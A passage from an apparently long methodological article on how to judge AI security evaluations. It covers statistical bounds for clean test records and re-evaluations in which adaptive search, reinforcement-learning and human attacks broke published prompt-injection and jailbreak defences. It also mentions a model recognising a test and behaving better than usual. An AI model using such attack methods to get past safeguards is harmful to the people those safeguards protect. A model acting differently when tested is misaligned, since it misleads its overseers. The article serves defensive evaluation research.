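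Suppose a company offers a chatbot online and closes an account after 20 suspicious queries. The results of Nasr and colleagues give a rough idea of how well this would work. When Spotlighting protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, their search attack succeeded in 99% of scenarios, and half of these successes needed no more than 14 queries. The company's limit would leave about half of the scenarios open to attack. With the same defence on GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded in only 47% of scenarios, and the median success took more than 70 queries. The limit would then stop most of the successful attacks, assuming the attacker didn't adapt to it.

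A query limit works only if the company notices the attacks and prevents the attacker from starting again. If the limit is 20 queries per account, an attacker with 50 accounts has 1,000. The limit in the paper must also match the limit on the service. One test by He and colleagues allows 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests, or up to 20,000 in total. A real service is more likely to count calls per account or per hour than per harmful request.

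An attacker could also make thousands of attempts on one system and then need only a few on another. Jain and colleagues replayed the unchanged inputs from 62 successful contests. Against the model they had originally worked on, the inputs worked again in 67% of trials, so one person's success can spare others the search. Against a different model, they worked in only 12% of trials overall, but inputs that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

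The case for unlimited attempts is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. The attacker runs the model on their own computer, where nobody counts queries or closes accounts. Nasr and colleagues attacked Meta SecAlign, a downloadable model trained to resist prompt injection, and succeeded in 96% of scenarios, with a median of 37 queries. A tester who stopped after ten queries would have seen most of these attacks fail, but an attacker with a copy of the model could continue.

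Downloadable weights also weaken the limits that products built on them place on attackers. Suppose the recruiter's tool from the earlier example runs on such a model. Even if an applicant can submit only one CV and never sees the tool's response, they can test thousands of hidden instructions on a private copy of the model and submit the one that works best. The attack may still fail because the tool's own instructions and filters may differ from the private copy's, but the one-submission limit no longer restricts how many instructions the applicant can try.

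A limit on the number of attempts belongs in the threat model if somebody enforces it on real attackers, and the paper should say who enforces it and how. It should also say whether the attacker may practise on similar systems first. If anyone can run the model at home, an attacker is limited only by computing power, money and patience. Researchers can still measure how much an attack costs, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do, but a limit of ten or twenty attempts would restrict only the tester.

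### Rounds in cryptography

Cryptographers also test new designs in rounds, but their rounds last a year or more, and anyone may attack the published designs. NIST invited proposals for a new encryption standard in 1997, accepted fifteen candidates in 1998, reduced them to five in 1999 and chose the winner in 2000, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Many of the attackers had designed rival candidates, so they had good reason to look hard for weaknesses, whereas researchers who test their own defence usually have the opposite incentive.

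In the 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that cryptographers had needed less than six years to arrive at AES, which he called "basically perfect", while researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break after more than six years of work on adversarial examples.

Even years of public attacks can fail to expose a fatal weakness. SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to be safe from quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a later NIST competition in 2017. It passed three rounds, and in July 2022 NIST selected it for a fourth. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key from the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack relied on a theorem that had been available since 1997. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure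 and told people not to use it.

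## What does a clean record over a fixed number of rounds prove?

A clean record, meaning an evaluation in which no attack succeeded, cannot prove that a defence is secure. SIKE withstood almost five years of public attacks before one of them broke it. A clean record is still evidence against a high success rate, because a long run of failures would be very unlikely if an attack usually worked. A short formula gives the highest success rate that remains plausible.

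### The zero-success bound

Suppose a tester runs n campaigns against a defence with the same attack program, each from a fresh start, and all of them fail. Let p be the break rate, the probability that a campaign succeeds. If the campaigns are independent and p is the same for each, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n.

Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

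upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the break rate. For small p, taking logarithms shows that the bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which makes np about 3.

| Clean campaigns | Exact upper bound on the break rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
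| 59 | just under 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |

After ten clean campaigns, the tester cannot rule out that the attack breaks the defence one time in four. If it does, another ten campaigns would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester needs 59 clean campaigns to bring the upper bound on the attack's success rate below 5%.

Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature to 1975. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it again in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications.

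The 95% confidence level means that a defence with a break rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the break rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. If twenty teams each ran ten campaigns against defences with a true break rate of 26%, on average one team would get a clean record by luck, and that team would be the most likely to publish.

The probability of a given break rate after a clean record depends on what one believed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which radiologists gave a new contrast agent to 167 patients and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and someone who expected the new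 one to be similar would get a limit of 0.11%. For defences, past experience would mostly raise the limit, because attackers have broken so many earlier ones. Choosing a supposedly neutral starting belief doesn't solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten clean trials, different neutral choices give 95% limits from almost zero to 23.8%.

Ordinary error bars are useless for a clean record. Their width depends on how much the results vary, and a clean record has no variation, so the width is zero, as if the tester had shown that the break rate is exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against ordinary error bars in any language-model test with fewer than a few hundred data points.

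The tester also has to fix n in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bound designed for a fixed number of trials loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking it and stops testing when it looks good enough.

### What counts as one trial

The formula works for prompts as well as campaigns. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a list of 520 adversarial prompts. If none of them produces a harmful output, the upper bound on how often a prompt from such a list works is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This can't be compared directly with the 26% from ten clean campaigns, which is an upper bound on how often a whole attack works.

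When an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. If the expert settles early on a bad idea, all hundred may fail for the same reason. Counting those failures as a hundred trials gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, while counting them as one trial gives 95%, which rules out almost nothing. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by inflating the number of trials in this way.

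The same applies to the contests that Jain and colleagues staged between language models. The attacker remembered its earlier attempts, so each contest counts as a single trial. A defender that won all five of its contests against one attacker in one scenario could still have a true loss rate of up to 45% there.

Prompts on a fixed list don't build on each other, but they may not be independent either. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the design effect:

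design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect would be 1.9, making the list equivalent to about 274 independent prompts. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same ρ, the design effect would be 3.4 and the bound almost 2%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that when ρ is 1, each family counts as a single observation. Kaur treats the design-effect correction as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model of the grouping for the final figure.

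A tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because the estimate depends on whether successful attacks fall in the same families, and no attack succeeded. The tester must instead take ρ from tests of a similar system or assume a pessimistic value.

Testers must also choose whether to count prompts or responses, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a 95% range for the share of prompts that led to such a response (0.33% to 3.09%), but they can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more for deployment because users receive responses.

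The number of attempts can greatly change the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its single most predictable response. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

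A record may also look clean because the judge missed a successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a treatment is reported to have had no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a judge misses half of all successful attacks, the upper bound for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.15%.

### Which attackers the bound covers

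The bound applies to future attackers only if they come from the same population as the testers. Ten runs of one program from random starting points are a sample of that program's possible runs, so they support a conclusion about the eleventh run, but not about a different program or a person with a new idea.

Kaur argues that a longer test doesn't remove this condition. A defence might fail on only one group of inputs. If testers hardly ever try those inputs and real attackers nearly always do, the defence will probably have a clean record in testing but fail against nearly every real attack. Something similar happened to Spotlighting, which held up well against static attacks but not against the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues.

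Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had sent to chatbots, to see how well the benchmarks represent real use. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. But most of those questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

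Developers can also make the tests unrepresentative by tuning a defence to pass them. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes a method engineers use to certify equipment and applies it to classifiers, and it discusses systems that developers have already adjusted in order to pass. If developers kept changing a defence until ten particular attacks failed, those ten failures are no longer a fair sample even of similar attacks.

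Even for the right population, the bound applies only to the average break rate. A break rate of 5% could mean that every attacker has a 5% chance of success, or that one attacker in twenty knows a trick that always works. If that attacker publishes the trick, the others can use it too, and the old average no longer describes them.

Testers also have to allow for attackers who try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. Developers often divide such a task into steps and start the agent several times at each one. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The developers want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use.

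According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, those forty failures justify the claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed. An agent that starts over needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs four in total. When each step succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of reaching this within B attempts is roughly Bp^4 for the first agent and (Bp)^4/24 for the second. The second chance grows much faster as B increases.

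Both figures depend on the agent's chance of succeeding at a step never being higher in use than in the test, whatever the agent has learned since. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the test does not check it. An attacker who learns from failures can violate it. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won contests only when they could see their earlier attempts. A tester who had run only the contests without this history would have had a clean record and badly underestimated attackers who learn.

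### How much a clean record should change a belief

An upper bound shows which break rates remain plausible, but not how far a clean record should change a reader's mind. Kaur measures this by comparing two hypotheses about a system, one in which its risk is elevated and one in which its risk is acceptable. For a fixed list of n prompts, let the harm rate be p_u under the first hypothesis and p_s under the second. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is

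Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of a clean record from the risky system divided by the probability of one from the acceptable system. Multiplying the odds that the system is risky by Λ gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

If the two possible harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record over 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% chance of being right would lower that to about 44% after seeing the clean record. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the 50% would fall to about 7%. A clean record is weaker evidence when failures are rare, because even the riskier system would usually have a clean record.

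Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit of reassurance halves the odds that the system is risky. The two clean records provide 0.38 and 3.78 bits.

The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest shift that a single result could produce within the testing budget. Kaur defines one ceiling for reassuring results and another for incriminating ones. On a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring result possible is a clean record, so testers can calculate the first ceiling before the test by putting the largest number of prompts the budget allows into the formula for Λ. Rescoring or regrouping the results later cannot raise the ceiling.

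A clean record over 100,000 independent prompts can provide only very weak evidence against rare failures. Kaur calculates that for any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean record reduces the odds that the system has that rate, rather than half that rate, by less than half.

Kaur also argues that a clean record can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean record gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and a single failure gives 2.8. As Kaur acknowledges, a tester would expect about five failures at the 1% rate, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate. This doesn't show that a clean record can outweigh a working attack when the claim is that no attack works.

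### From prompts to campaigns

A harm rate depends on the attacker as well as the system, so Kaur extends the method to any attack procedure by using two elicitation rates. Applied to a defence, q1 is the probability that a campaign succeeds if the defence is weak, and q0 is the probability that it succeeds if the defence is acceptable. The evidence from n independent campaigns that all fail is

bits = n × |log2[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]|.

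Suppose q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1. A weak defence then survives a campaign with probability 0.1 and an acceptable one with probability 0.9. Survival is nine times as likely if the defence is acceptable, so one failed campaign provides log2(9) = 3.17 bits of evidence that it is. If the harm rate per prompt were 0.1% for a weak defence and 0.05% for an acceptable one, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without harm, to provide as much evidence.

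If the attack succeeds against weak and acceptable defences at the same rate of 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence about which kind of defence was tested. A small difference between the rates provides little evidence. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than a single failed campaign in the first example. Kaur concludes that an attack's informativeness should be judged by how well it separates weak defences from acceptable ones, rather than by the usual attack success rate.

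One failed campaign can provide 3.17 bits even though the zero-success bound after one campaign is 95%, because the two calculations rest on different assumptions. The bound allows for every possible break rate, while the example allows for only two, 90% and 10%. A defence with a break rate of 30% fits neither hypothesis and would survive a single campaign 70% of the time. If weak defences typically had a break rate of 30%, the same failed campaign would provide only 0.36 bits. Readers also need to know what counts as acceptable, since the acceptable defence in the example is still broken in one campaign in ten.

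### How much evidence is enough

Kaur ties the evidence a tester needs to the cost of being wrong. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O0 be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. On average, deploying costs less than waiting once the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1/L or lower. Since the odds after the test are O0 × Λ, a clean record is good enough if Λ is no higher than the threshold

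τ = 1/(L × O0).

A regulator might consider an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and start from even odds, which sets the threshold at 0.01. For a fixed list of prompts, reaching it takes 915 clean results when the two harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

If campaigns succeed against 90% of weak defences and 10% of acceptable ones, three clean campaigns are enough. A more pessimistic regulator, who starts from nine-to-one odds that the defence is weak, needs four. If campaigns succeed against 90% of weak defences and 85% of acceptable ones, the first regulator needs 12 clean campaigns and the pessimistic one needs 17. In these examples, the number of campaigns needed depends much more on how well the attack distinguishes weak defences from acceptable ones than on the regulator's initial opinion.

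The formula is harder to apply to publication because a delay harms the authors, while a false claim of robustness mostly harms people who rely on the defence. Authors who choose L themselves may therefore set it too low.

Kaur turns these calculations into a "claims ladder", a table of how many independent prompts a tester needs for each kind of claim. Each column is a possible harm rate for the risky system. For claims that compare two systems, the acceptable one has half that rate.

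| Claim after a clean record | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of elevated risk have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
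| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A clean record on AdvBench's 520 prompts supports every claim in the first column except the last. In the second column, it supports only the upper bound, since a system that fails on one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur checked eight widely used test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and found most of them large enough to detect failures that occur once in a hundred prompts but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

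These figures apply to judging one system. Showing that a defence has reduced the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% is harder, because both rates are uncertain. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,679 prompts for each version.

When failures are too rare to detect with a list of any feasible length, Kaur advises testers to say that a clean record is inconclusive and to rely on other kinds of evidence. The paper also includes a template for reporting the quantities behind a claim.

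### The limits of the method

Kaur claims no new mathematics. The central calculation comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and Kaur's contribution is to apply it to the design of AI evaluations. The results depend on harm rates that nobody has measured well. Kaur takes these rates from a few published estimates and considers the broad conclusions more reliable than the exact percentages.

The elicitation rates are even harder to estimate. The values of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrative and do not come from any real attack. To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a system they already know to be vulnerable. To estimate q0, they would need systems they already know to be acceptable, and it is hard to be sure that any system is acceptable under adversarial attack. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q0 when nobody can estimate it directly. This is a cautious choice because a higher q0 makes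 a failed campaign less informative. If a model can recognise a test and behave better than usual, the attack may work well on the control but fail on the real target for reasons unrelated to safety. The formula will then overstate the evidence.

The ladder's numbers are large because prompts are sampled one by one, so finding a failure that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur says the conclusions would change if adaptive search could find rare failures with less effort, and calls whether it can the most important open question about the results.

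Researchers have made some progress on the related problem of estimating how often a model produces a rare output. Angell and colleagues change a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals.

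Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They pause many half-written responses, copy those that look likely to turn harmful and drop some of the rest, adjusting the weights so that the final estimate stays correct on average. In their main test, the harmful result had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Directly sampling 14,336 responses, the number they used, would have had about an 84% chance of producing no harmful result. Their best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but when they chose which responses to copy by harmfulness score alone, the method was less than half as efficient as direct sampling.

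An older technique could in principle save much more. It divides a rare event into stages and measures the chance of getting from each to the next. A one-in-a-billion failure might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance that a few hundred samples might be enough to measure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to the internal activity of small models with one, two or four layers, and estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their estimates are only as good as their statistical approximation of that activity. They also found that methods which search through input text often find no input that triggers the rare output, and then return an estimate of exactly zero although the true probability is higher.

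All three methods estimate how often a failure occurs for a given prompt or distribution of inputs, but an attacker can change the prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which predicts how often failures will appear as the number of users grows, has the same limitation. It assumes that queries in deployment will resemble those in the test, although real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

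## How often do defences that passed their authors' tests fail later?

Passing its authors' tests is weak evidence that a defence will withstand other attackers. In a re-evaluation, other researchers attack a published defence with their own methods. The three best-known re-evaluations covered 34 defences and found serious weaknesses in 32. But the researchers chose which defences to attack, so these results don't give the failure rate of defences in general.

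### Image classifiers

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of distortion that the 2019 checklist later warned about. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, keeping to the threat model in each paper.

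Some of these defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as compressing the image. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as normal to get its answer, but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Other defences altered each image at random, so a gradient calculated for one random alteration was a poor guide to the next. They solved this by averaging the gradient over many alterations.

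The table compares robust accuracy in five of the original papers with the later result.

| Defence | Original | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding each pixel as a row of on-off values, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image (best version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 33% | 0% |
| Using a generative model to clean the image | 46% | 9% |
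| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The two defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. The defence in the first row added pixel recoding to the same kind of training and was weaker than that training alone.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether this change had made the results reliable. They picked thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. If they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They published the results for all thirteen.

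All thirteen defences failed, although ten of the papers had included an adaptive attack. Most of the defended classifiers did no better under attack than a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to each paper's authors, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked. The attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. However, no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

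### Twelve defences for language models

The largest re-evaluation of language-model defences is the study by Nasr and colleagues, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks. It makes five attempts per session and sees a score after each one. After 32 sessions on a target, the researchers update the model to favour what scored well.
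- Search attacks keep a pool of promising texts and ask a language model to write new variants of them, for up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers took part in the prize competition.

Nasr and colleagues tried only the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. The table shows the best automated result for each defence. The search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except the one for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

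| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text | search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | search | 95% |
| RPO | adds a protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against injections | reinforcement learning | 100% |
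| Meta SecAlign | trains the model against injections | search | 96% |
| Protect AI | filters text | search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filters text | search | 94% |
| PIGuard | filters text | search | 71% |
| Model Armor | filters text | search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | reinforcement learning | every case |
| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its actions | search | 89% |

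Most of these rates are above 90%, whereas most of the original papers reported rates near zero. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

With the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% once the researchers had supplied that information. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text.

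Attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rise from as low as 1% with static attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones, but this gap also depends on the underlying model. The table gives the success rates with and without Spotlighting.

| Model | No defence, static | No defence, search | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
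| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |

The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model that already resisted the static attack. On Gemini, Spotlighting made little difference to either attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time even without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly in a static test on that model. The search succeeded 28 percentage points less often on GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting than without it, so the defence may have helped there. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on that model, but they did not test this.

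They compared the search with human attackers on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using many different attackers than for the claim that a typical person beats a program.

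The attack on Data Sentinel also shows that a short test can miss a successful attack. At the start of training, the defence blocked the attacker's simple attempts and the scores stayed uniformly low. Midway through, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them until it could beat the defence. A tester who stopped while the scores were still low would have seen no successful attacks and no sign that one was close.

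### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Companies can run longer tests than most academic authors can. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are language models trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all harmful questions in a field.

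*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten test questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

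None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

One other report appeared to describe a successful attack, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. They did not count it because the filter had worked. A real attacker would still have received the text, so the clean record applies to the filters, not to the whole system that participants attacked.

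The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The contest participants had not attacked this version. The evidence for it came from automated tests with about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% of which succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak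 and that another was a borderline case.

If the challenge had lasted five days, Anthropic would have reported no failures. The prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that it announced on the third day may have contributed to participants' late successes. The grader also gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although it could update them in normal use.

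*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the older design and three newer ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table's last column counts attacks that got the model to answer all eight at that level.

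| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Contestants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, but experts working outside the contest did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The contest result alone would have suggested that none existed.

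The production system faced 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that it had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested. But it also received the fewest queries, 198,000. At the older design's rate of four complete jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, that many queries would produce 1.1 complete jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. This calculation generously treats the queries as independent. The results are therefore consistent with either a real improvement or no improvement.

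Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries". The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to qualify. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak relies on the stricter requirement of all eight.

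The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reported that, for some models and types of request, experts now take longer to find them. Filters can therefore make attacks take longer even when they do not prevent them.

### Why the original tests missed the weaknesses

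Many of the failures occurred because developers had tested their defences on static sets of attacks, especially when they had also trained the defences on similar attacks. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that a benchmark's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

Other papers did use an optimiser, but a weak one. "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" (2018) tested a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, using a single gradient step based on a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each of many steps and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" (2018), which proposed resizing images at random, dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues successfully carried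 out an attack of that kind.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many authors had designed their attack to maximise a quantity that did not reliably indicate success, so even a perfect optimiser could have reached the highest possible value without fooling the classifier. In other papers, the authors reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence and did not adjust it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues think this happened partly because papers on attacks usually present only the final version, not how the researchers found it or what they had tried before.

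Small changes to an attack can be enough to break a defence. The original evaluation of *Circuit Breakers* included an attack on the model's internal representation of the text. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-tests a different jailbreak defence, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded every time against both released models.

Authors also have a reason not to look for such changes, because, as Carlini argues, breaking their own defence leaves them with little to publish. The 2018 results show that careful testing could also make a defence look worse than a less carefully tested one. The paper on cascade adversarial training attacked its own defence with a strong optimiser and reported 16% accuracy, while another paper from the same conference reported 80%. In later tests, the 16% held up almost exactly, but the 80% fell to 30%.

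### Are these failure rates typical?

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences in their 2020 study to illustrate different ideas, not at random. If the sample had been random, thirteen failures would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of similar defences fail. The actual rate could be lower, because researchers who look for instructive targets may favour defences that seem breakable, and those who fail to break a defence may be less likely to publish.

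The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample because it covered every eligible defence from one conference. It excluded two defences with proofs of robustness and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model's internals. If all three had held up, the failure rate would have been seven in twelve instead of seven in nine.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an AI agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions hidden in that text cannot change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful, but including them would have made the overall results look better for defenders.

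A broader sample gives a lower figure. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers, and 13 of them, about one in four, lost more than ten percentage points of robust accuracy. The true failure rate is probably higher, since tailored attacks might have broken more.

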